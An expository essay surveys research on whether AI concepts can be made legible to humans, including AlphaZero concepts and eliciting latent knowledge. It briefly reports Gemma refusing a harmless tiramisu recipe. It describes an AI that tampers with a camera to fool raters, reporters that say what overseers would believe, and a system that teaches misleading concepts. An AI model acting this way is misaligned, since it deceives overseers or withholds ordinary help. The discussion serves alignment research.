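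Eisenstat's paper works with probabilities, while the desk story is about particular texts. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* develops a version for particular data, in which a main program draws a picture with the help of shorter strings. For two red squares on a black background, a good set of strings includes one for the idea of a red square and one for each particular square. The method fails on a long random sequence in which 70 percent of the digits are ones. Each digit carries only about 0.88 bits of information, but a string can't be shorter than one bit, so the program gains nothing by storing the 70 percent as a concept. Eisenstat's possible remedy is to measure each string by its probability instead of its length.

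In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a weaker condition, almost perfect condensation. Roughly, each concept must be recoverable from any large enough share of the observations it affects. If the concepts in two such condensations are also well separated, meaning they affect clearly different sets of observations, the two sets of concepts match one to one. Without separation, each concept in one condensation is still determined by a small set of concepts in the other.

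The weaker result may be more useful for legibility than it seems, because it limits how many human concepts a translation needs. If a machine's concept depends on three yes-or-no concepts, the operators can name all three in 36 bits and list the answer for each of the eight combinations in another 8. The total is 44 bits, less than half of what the leaky bucket needed. The limit helps less if each of the three concepts can take thousands of values, because the rule for combining them may then be long again.

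Eisenstat's clearest example uses a collection of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of rolling two of them, and the concepts are the biases. He calls the example artificial and asks for better examples. Ordinary scenes are harder because large and small features overlap. A concept for a tree's shape should be recoverable even if we ignore one of its branches, but we can't work out the shape without looking at that branch if it is large. The theorem works best when there is a wide gap in size between one concept and the next, and a tree and its branches may be too close in size.

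## Evidence on shared concepts, and on concepts humans lack

The translation theorems are about ideal agents, so researchers have to compare real networks to find out whether they learn similar concepts. The best-known claim that they do comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become larger and more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn only from pictures and others only from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of people who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same things, and a good enough learner should be able to work out what those things are.

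### How much networks agree

Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which inputs produce similar activations in each. Activations can't be compared entry by entry, because two networks' lists of numbers may differ in length and the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other. They gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each of 1,024 items, they found its nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the ten other items with the most similar activations. The score is the average share of these neighbours that two networks have in common. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, and two with identical neighbours would score 1.

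More capable language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16. This is well above chance but hard to interpret. Suppose the items fall into 16 categories of 64, and both networks sort every item into the right category but pick its neighbours at random from that category. Each network picks 10 of the other 63 items in the category, so they would score about 10/63, or 0.16. The networks would also score about 0.16 if they chose identical neighbours for 15 percent of the items and unrelated neighbours for the rest. An operator could rely on broad categories in the first case, and on fine distinctions about a small part of the world in the second. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

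"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared the internal representations of 78 vision networks. Networks that did well on a wide range of standard tasks had closely similar representations, while those of weak networks varied more. One explanation is that few representations are good enough for many tasks, so networks that can do many tasks have fewer ways to differ.

Another explanation is mathematical. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. Ideally, such a network gives them a similarity that equals, up to a constant,

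log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b))]

If buckets and water each appear in 10 percent of moments and appear together in 5 percent, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, then sentences occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures. A network trained on the sentences should therefore learn the same similarities as one trained on the pictures.

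Real captions leave out details, so two very different buckets may both be captioned "a bucket". When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, language models matched vision networks more closely, as the argument predicts. They also acknowledged that a belief in free speech is easy to write down but hard to photograph. Many concepts that operators care about, such as consent or deception, are also hard to photograph, so a comparison based on captioned pictures tells us little about them.

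### What remains after better measurement

Some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traced this to two causes. Measures that compare all similarities at once come out too high if the activations have many entries and researchers test few items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Doubling the depth of two 24-layer networks, for example, raises the number of pairs from 576 to 2,304.

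To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions at random, searched for the best match again, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold near the top of the scores from the shuffled data and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.02, for example, a score of 0.16 becomes 0.14. Anything below the threshold counts as zero.

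Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. For one standard overall measure, the correlation between agreement and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. The more capable networks agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the items are. They therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge only on which items are neighbours.

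*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. To separate the two, the researchers connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted how many links two networks share. This agreement also survived calibration and generally grew with network size, so they concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

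The tree is less global than it sounds because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree's links, so some of the agreement may be local agreement counted twice.

You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the two networks, and the trend weakened. But the penalty was severe. In the setting they call moderate, a difference of 1 percent reduces the credit to 0.37, and 10 percent leaves almost nothing. Two people could easily agree that a wolf is more like a dog than like a cat and still get almost no credit by this measure.

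### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange texts in the same pattern, we should be able to translate between them without knowing in advance which points correspond. Similarly, we can match two unlabeled maps of the same country if the towns form an irregular enough pattern.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that some networks produce to summarise a text. They used one network to embed a million short texts and another to embed a million different ones. Their program, vec2vec, learns to turn one network's embeddings into the other's. A second program learns to distinguish the translations from real embeddings, while vec2vec learns to produce translations it can't distinguish. Vec2vec is also penalised when an embedding translated there and back doesn't return to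 where it started, or when similar texts don't stay similar after translation.

Each test checked whether the correct embedding, out of 8,192 candidates, was the closest to the translated one. Three of the networks were built on an earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly even without translation. The other pairs are more informative because their untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance, while vec2vec's translations were closest to the correct embedding 82 to 100 percent of the time.

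Performance was much worse on text less like the training data, which came from Wikipedia. On medical records, accuracy for the networks with different origins ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Accuracy for translation to and from CLIP, a network that had learned from pictures as well as text, ranged from roughly zero to 72 percent, even though all the test inputs were text. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues picked the best of several attempts.

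This is nevertheless stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because the translations preserve enough meaning to be useful. For some pairs of networks, Jha and colleagues recovered information about up to 80 percent of a set of company emails from translated embeddings alone. This result is compatible with the finding that distances differ, because they compared text with text rather than text with pictures, and their translator can stretch one network's space to fit the other's.

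However, a translator between two machines provides only part of what operators need for conceptual legibility, because it could map one unreadable concept onto another without giving a short description of either. The emails are also inputs that people wrote, and a network that keeps enough information to reconstruct an email may still use its own concepts to decide what to do with it.

### Would minds with other data agree?

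All these networks learned from photographs and text that people chose to produce. They may agree because they share this source, in which case a mind that learned from something else might have quite different concepts. Huh and colleagues mention a related worry, that researchers favour systems that resemble people and build them for the same few kinds of hardware.

The objection has practical consequences for operators. While a system learns from human data, they benefit from the agreement whatever its cause. But if human data is the cause, they may lose the agreement once the system learns mostly from its own experiments, which is also when they would most want to inspect its reasoning.

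An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by independently varying the source of the data and the world the data describes. The table lists three comparisons and what each explanation predicts for each.

| Networks compared | If the world's structure causes agreement | If shared human data causes it |
|---|---|---|
| one learns from people's photographs, the other from unselected footage taken by drifting cameras | still high | lower |
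| one learns from photographs, the other from sonar recordings of the same places | high for whatever both sensors can detect | near chance |
| one learns from writing about our world, the other from writing about an invented world with different regularities | lower | still high |

The networks should also differ in architecture and training method, since similarities in either could cause agreement too. The first explanation might well hold for physical objects and the second for social concepts.

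Comparing networks with brains would not settle whether they share a representation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes this test because, if they do, whatever pushes networks towards that representation should also make them more like brain activity. But language models learn from text that people produced, so some resemblance is expected either way.

Philosophers have raised other difficulties. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but argues that the Platonic explanation is unmotivated, partly because the events that make up reality are not a representation, so networks cannot converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. Suppose the same activation pattern appears when a cauldron is full and when somebody has spilled water on the floor. The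 pattern might mean "full", with occasional mistakes, or it might mean "full or spilled". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Two networks that share the pattern would get a perfect similarity score either way, so an operator can't use the score to determine which meaning is right. The paper suggests studying how a network uses a representation in a task, which would at least show what depends on it.

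Chess offers a partial test of the shared-data objection. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that linear probes could reliably recover many human chess concepts from its activations, though often incompletely. Human data can't explain this result, but AlphaZero and human players play the same small game, with rules that people invented, and probes can find only concepts that people already have.

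### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero also plays better than any human, so it may have concepts that humans lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint 2023, PNAS 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search that tries out possible continuations. Schut and colleagues started from positions in which two late versions of the system, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they looked for a direction in the network's activations that gives a higher reading at every step of the continuation AlphaZero chose than at the same step of worse continuations it had considered. Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 5) and then (4, 2, 1) in the chosen continuation, and (1, 1, 5) and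 then (1, 3, 1) in a rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) works because its readings are 2 and 4 in the chosen continuation and 1 and 1 in the rejected one. Many directions usually work, so the method prefers those with few nonzero entries. When AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the chosen continuation should have the lower readings instead.

Most directions found this way are useless to a student, because they apply to a single position or capture something already known. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. They also trained it on random positions, to check whether any practice would have helped as much. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

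The novelty filter used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on both sets and found the main directions in which the activations varied within each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed another 27.1 percent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

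The novelty filter only compares games, so a concept that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use could pass it. The teachability filter has a similar weakness, because an earlier version of AlphaZero may easily learn something that a human finds hard, or the reverse. The four grandmasters were therefore needed to test whether human experts lacked the concepts and could learn them.

Each of them attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gives percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

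| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| all | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the second set may have been easier. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

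In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the position around the enemy king and makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. With another concept, about gaining space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

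Schut and colleagues did not give the grandmasters a definition. They describe the bishop concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. Most strong players would say they already do this, so the description doesn't identify what was new. The researchers also measured how the new concepts relate to familiar ones, and found strong links to "space" and "recapture". They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant in a position. If so, an operator could recognise most of the concepts AlphaZero uses and still be surprised by how it combines them.

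### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. They want people to coin new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

They expect the difference to grow, because a machine that surpasses people can by definition do things we don't yet know how to do. The Platonic experiments don't refute this, because they mostly compare machines with other machines, which could become more like each other while becoming less like us.

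Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be possible for any machine concept. But without the word "house", people would find it hard to talk about houseboats, because they would have to describe a house each time. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded readers that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

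Their method adds a new, initially meaningless word to a language model's vocabulary. The researchers put the word into requests, pair each request with a better and a worse response, and adjust only the numbers that represent the word until the model favours the better responses. The rest of the model doesn't change, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Researchers taught Gemma, a language model from Google, new words for answer length and for variety. In their tests, the ordinary model never complied when asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on answers of the right length. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number. Its guesses varied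 far more when the request included the new word for variety.

Both words teach the machine a human concept. Legibility requires teaching humans the machine's concepts, which Hewitt and colleagues attempted with a word for responses that Gemma itself rates highly. Gemma answered each request several times and graded its answers, and the researchers trained the word on those with the highest and lowest grades. When they asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma graded the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not good" answers, a combination they had not used in training the word, the average was 3.2. In one case, Gemma refused to provide a tiramisu recipe, citing hazardous ingredients.

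The researchers learned that Gemma tends to grade refusals low, but they could have seen this from the grades without a new word. More importantly, they trained the word entirely on Gemma's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that it corresponds to a concept Gemma uses when writing an ordinary answer. Schut and colleagues went further. When they strengthened the directions in AlphaZero's activations that matched known strategic concepts, it solved more puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that directions found by their method can affect its play.

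### Does a taught concept count?

Yudkowsky's principle refers to the operators' mental language but doesn't specify whether that includes concepts they learn later. Once operators have learned a machine's concept well enough to think with it, its name is a short description for them, as "covalent bond" is for chemists. On a literal reading, a concept they have been taught therefore satisfies the principle.

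But people can use a name for a concept without understanding it. A user can ask Gemma for a "good" answer in Gemma's sense without knowing what the word covers. A reasonable test of understanding is whether operators can predict what the machine will do in new cases, including cases chosen because the machine's concept and the nearest human one give different answers. The grandmasters were tested on new cases, but not on cases chosen this way, and after their lessons they still disagreed with AlphaZero more often than not. This was a good result for a few hard puzzles per concept, but an operator who has to approve a plan would need to do much better.

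It also matters who chooses the lessons, because a machine whose own goal is to be legible could teach words that fit badly but satisfy its operators. AlphaZero had no such incentive, because it selects moves to win games and the researchers extracted the lessons themselves. Chess players can also test an idea by playing it. Operators have neither protection when they learn concepts from a system trained to make them feel that they understand, especially if they can carry out the plan only once.

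Even with honest teaching, a team that learned one concept a day would need more than eleven years to learn 4,096 of them, and retraining the machine could make some of the lessons obsolete. Teaching is therefore most useful for a few foreign concepts that important decisions depend on, in a system that otherwise reasons in concepts its operators already have.

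## Eliciting latent knowledge, or how to tell honest translation from imitation

Operators who cannot read a machine's concepts and have no time to learn them can still ask it questions, but they can check only the answers they already know. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made this difficulty a research problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. They define latent knowledge as facts that a trained network represents but that people cannot see for themselves. They wanted a training method for getting the network to report these facts honestly.

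### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI controls a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. Unlike the diamond maximizer, it has no written definition of diamond and relies on human ratings. Its main part is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show next. People rate predicted footage, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions with the highest predicted rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the raters rely on the footage.

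The AI may therefore choose actions that leave the diamond missing while the camera still shows it in place. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to keep adding sensors to guard against the AI's own actions. They argued that a predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering somewhere. So they proposed attaching a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

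People can train the reporter only on videos where they are sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do well on those videos: a **direct translator**, which reports what the predictor's world model represents as true, and a **human simulator**, which reports what a human judge would conclude from the visible evidence.

To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the judges each reason with their own Bayes net, a diagram of variables and arrows that gives the probability of each variable once some of the others are known. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the judges' net has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports its location in the judges' terms. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted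 footage from the predictor, then reasons about them as a judge would.

Suppose a thief will get in and make the camera replay an old recording. Before seeing any footage, the judges think there is a 90 percent chance that the diamond stays safe, a 9 percent chance that somebody takes it in full view, and a 1 percent chance that somebody takes it and fakes the picture. The predicted footage shows the diamond, which rules out an open theft:

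P(safe given the picture) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) = 0.989

The human simulator answers "yes" with 99 percent confidence. But the predictor's calculation includes the signal that starts the recording. If it gives a 97 percent probability that the pedestal is empty, the direct translator answers "no".

| Situation | Picture | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody breaks in | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
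| a thief takes the diamond in full view | empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and its edge shows | crooked photograph | no | no | no |
| a thief replays a recording | diamond | none, because nobody can tell | no | yes |

Only the last row separates the two reporters, and it has no label. If both give a probability of 0.99 to every correct label, each gets a penalty of about 0.01 per video, or 10 over a thousand videos, by the usual −log p rule. The loss that gradient descent minimizes therefore doesn't favour the direct translator. Labelling mistakes can even favour the human simulator. If the judges wrongly labelled five of the thousand videos "yes" because they missed a theft, the human simulator's total penalty would stay at 10, but the direct translator's would rise to about 33.

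### Getting better labels

ARC tests ideas in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who tries to describe a possible world in which it fails. That world doesn't have to be likely, but in it the reporter must give a clearly wrong answer to a simple question even though the predictor represents the right one. A method that loses this game may still work in practice, but Christiano and colleagues feared that methods tested only on today's systems could stop working soon after AI surpassed people, leaving no time to find others.

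One of their proposals has a trusted person operate the building and try to fool the other judges. The operator knows what he did, so his labels are correct even when an observer's would be wrong. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that people could think of, and the operator exploits one while an observer happens to check only three others. A reporter that simulated this observer would give the wrong answer. But it could instead simulate an observer who checks all hundred, and would then match every label. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

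Other AI systems could teach the judges that physics. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that these assistants are honest, which is already generous. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may learn some things with far fewer resources than any process that leaves people understanding them. For instance, a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold, might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A developer without the resources for the explanations would end up with judges who know less than the predictor, and the reporter could simulate those judges.

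People could instead adopt whatever world model predicts best, without discovering it themselves. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case the judges couldn't use it to answer their questions. This is the problem of ontology identification again. Christiano and colleagues thought that people who could watch such a model run might eventually recognise which parts correspond to familiar things. They wanted a procedure for this that would work on any model, but didn't have one.

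They were most worried about messy mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not look like concepts at all. They wrote that language models might do some of their thinking in ways "that may not have short explanations". Such thinking would not be conceptually legible. They couldn't say whether ontology identification made up half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth.

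### Choosing between reporters with the same answers

If the two reporters give the same answers, designers might favour the direct translator for some other property, such as simplicity. The human simulator has to contain the judges' whole model of the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Suppose the judges' model takes a million bits to write down. A penalty on complexity would then select the direct translator if its dictionary took 49,000 bits, enough for 4,096 familiar concepts under other labels, but the human simulator if the predictor's concepts were alien and the dictionary took 41 million bits.

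Designers can shorten the translation by training a reporter to answer only one question, but it can always become long again with a larger predictor whose concepts are stranger. So the complexity penalty works best when the predictor's concepts are already close to human ones. In that case operators might not need a reporter, because they could read much of the predictor's state themselves.

A penalty on computation looks more promising. The human simulator has to work through the judges' model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up a result the predictor has already calculated. However, if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking up an answer may mean combining many of them, and simulating a judge could take less computation. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample less decisive than the earlier ones. Somebody might find training questions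 that are hard to answer by simulating a judge but easy to answer from the predictor's state. Questions about an encrypted message wouldn't work, because probably neither reporter could answer them.

They also considered penalising reporters that depend on results the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, so this should penalise the human simulator, which needs the footage to answer. But a reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it found that either the diamond would be safe or the judges would believe it was. Suppose a thief takes control of the camera and decides later whether to steal the diamond. The judges are then certain to believe the diamond is safe before its fate is decided, so this reporter says "yes" too early.

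Another difference is that the direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the human simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage. Designers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and producing nonsense if it isn't. This check needs little extra code if the predictor is simple to describe, and a simulation of atoms can be simple to describe however many atoms it contains.

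Finally, designers can compare answers across inputs. It is suspicious if two videos are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could notice it. The counterexample is a reporter that simulates which answers would look consistent to a person making such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. The computation it requires depends mainly on the human model, so for a large enough predictor it could again require less computation than translation. They called this argument "very far from watertight".

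Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. In early 2022 his group, the Alignment Research Center, invited the public to propose solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* stated that every strategy found so far had a counterexample, though these might never come up in practice. The contest drew 197 proposals, and the center awarded $274,000 for 56 of them, in prizes ranging from $1,000 for an honourable mention to $20,000.

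### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

The tie between the two reporters is also the basis of a theorem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, begin by separating two properties of an answer y to a question about a variable Y:

- **Truthful:** y is the actual value of Y.
- **Honest:** y is the most probable value of Y according to the AI's own world model and what it has observed. In symbols, P_AI(Y = y given the observations) ≥ P_AI(Y = y′ given the observations) for every other value y′.

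A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an AI is truthful exactly when it is honest, provided it is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a reasonable way to train for honesty, though in practice an evaluator has to decide which answers count as true and can be wrong.

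Suppose an engineer labels a hundred programs as correct or faulty and always overlooks one kind of fault, which occurs in three of them. An honest AI that recognises this fault agrees with the engineer on 97 programs, while an AI that predicts the engineer's verdicts agrees on all 100. Friedl and colleagues call an AI robustly capable if it gets the best achievable score in every training situation, and in this example only the AI that predicts the verdicts does. More generally, Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI is dishonest. If the mistakes are random, so that the AI can't tell which three programs the engineer will get wrong, honest answers still have the best expected score.

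Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It states that training may produce an imitator of the evaluator instead of an honest AI, provided the training is "indifferent between robustly capable agents". This means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any AI with the best achievable score. The proof compares an AI that aims at the truth with one that aims to agree with the evaluator. Both get the best score because they give the same answers throughout training, but their answers differ when the evaluator makes a mistake.

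The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It shows that training *may* produce the imitator, but not how likely this is. Even that result follows almost directly from the condition of indifference, which assumes that training could produce any top-scoring AI, because the imitator is one of them. The theorem is still useful because it shows what a solution has to change. Feedback that depends only on an AI's behaviour cannot separate two AIs that behave identically in training, but a method that examines their activations might, because these can differ. Developers could also rely on the known tendency of gradient descent to favour simple functions, if they could show that the honest AI is the simpler one.

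A method can escape the theorem without solving the problem. Penalties on complexity and computation, for example, also use more than the answers, but ARC's counterexamples show how they could still select the human simulator.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside ontology mismatch, though they wonder what would count as an honest answer when a question refers to something missing from the AI's world model. The assumption makes the result more relevant to conceptual legibility, because even an AI that represents "the diamond is in the room" exactly as its operators do could learn to report what the operators would believe. Shared concepts don't guarantee honest reports, but they give operators something to read directly, if they can find it in the network.

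### Looking for hidden answers in language models

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from a research group that studies language models, describes the usual way to find out what a model believes as some variation on asking it. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an alternative, contrast-consistent search, which looks for the answer in the activations and needs no human labels. It writes each question in two versions, one followed by "yes" and one by "no", and trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being correct. With p₁ for the first version and p₂ for the second, the penalty is

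(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one version is correct. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The pair (0.5, 0.5) gets a penalty of 0.25, while (0.9, 0.1) gets only 0.01.

Truth satisfies this condition, but so does anything else that changes from yes to no between the two versions, including a human judge's opinion. In the replayed-recording case, the direct translator's pair would be (0.03, 0.97), with a penalty of 0.0009, and the human simulator's would be (0.99, 0.01), with a penalty of 0.0001. The false answer gets a slightly lower penalty because the judge is more confident. Training without labels avoids copying the labellers' mistakes, but a network that learned from human text may well represent human opinion somewhere, and the probe might find that instead of the truth. Benjamin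 Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in 2023, on empirical and conceptual grounds, that probes of this sort were still not lie detectors.

To test a probe properly, researchers need a network that represents the right answer but outputs a different one. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever a particular name appeared in the request, then tried to recover the correct answers from the activations. This is a better test than checking whether a probe agrees with a model that is already right. It is still easier than the diamond problem, because the researchers knew the correct answers and the questions used human concepts. A probe that passes these tests could still fail on a network that has no direction for the concept.

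Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to improve the feedback without inspecting the model's internals. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to every training example, such as how easily it falls for flattery. After training, the researchers describe a much better evaluator and hope that the model adjusts its answers to suit.

In their arithmetic experiment, a small language model saw a sum of one-digit numbers with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s, the evaluator's suggestibility, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The researchers then tested the model with a label that described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

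| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs, and the results with correct descriptions varied widely. In six runs the model learned to use the description, but in the other three it kept agreeing with wrong answers.

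If the values of s were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so a model without descriptions would score no higher by being honest. The descriptions showed when honesty earned more, which was whenever s was below 1. A model with descriptions had therefore already seen many evaluators who rewarded honesty, and the test required it to extend that pattern slightly. But in the diamond problem, no training example would include an evaluator who can detect a perfect fake.

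In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained another small model on slanted political articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated grader judged 64.8 percent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without labels. The model had scored 82.0 percent before training, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the scores as only a rough indication.

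Although ELK partly motivated this work, neither experiment tested hidden knowledge. A model given a description of a perfect judge could also simulate what ordinary people imagine such a judge would say, and so still be a human simulator.

### How far a reporter should extend a concept

Some researchers suspect that a fully automatic solution that works even slightly beyond the cases people can judge could be repeated to cover every case where the correct answer is "yes". Suppose a method takes a predictor and a limited set of cases that people can judge with certainty, and produces a reporter. The reporter may wrongly say "no", but it never wrongly says "yes", and it says "yes" in at least one case outside the original set. Because a "yes" is always right, people can add that case to the set and run the method again with a new predictor. If "yes" is correct in a hundred cases and people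 can judge ten of them, at most ninety rounds would cover the rest, as long as a suitable predictor can be found each time.

The final reporter would have to apply human concepts to situations unlike any that people had shown it. For example, an operation could turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Someone who asked only whether the dog would be healthy would not want the answer "yes". A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. The two cases differ because of what people want from dogs and diamonds. The training cases contained only factual answers, so it's unclear where the reporter would have learned what people want.

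The argument falls short of an impossibility proof, because its proponents found no contradiction and did not show that the repeated process would reach every case. One reply is that a reporter can answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, since an AI searching for a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe can avoid them. Most of the cases that worry operators are hidden rather than ambiguous, like the empty pedestal behind a replayed recording, and Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to such cases. The proponents answer that a reporter needs a lot of information about human values to distinguish mirror reversal, which goes too far, from rotation, which doesn't.

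Operators could avoid the problem in this example by also asking whether the dog will be able to eat, but they would have to think of the question. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world may also supply the missing information by determining the boundaries of some concepts. This is more plausible for "diamond" than for a landowner's airspace, whose limits people set for their own purposes.

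### ARC's later programme

ARC has since moved away from training reporters and toward a mathematical theory of explanation. It began with the presumption of independence, the habit of treating two things as unrelated until there is reason not to. If an alarm fails on one night in a thousand and a thief comes on one night in a thousand, we'd guess that both happen on one night in a million. We would raise that estimate if we learned that the thief cuts the alarm wire. On this approach, explaining a network means identifying the connections that correct such first guesses about its behaviour.

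This could help with the tampered camera. Normally, a predictor predicts an image of a diamond because its world model has a diamond in the room. If researchers had an explanation of how that happens in ordinary cases, the explanation would fail when the image came from a recording, and operators would get a warning even if nobody could say what was wrong. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the programme, lists this kind of anomaly detection as one use and estimating how likely a network is to produce rare and extreme outputs as another.

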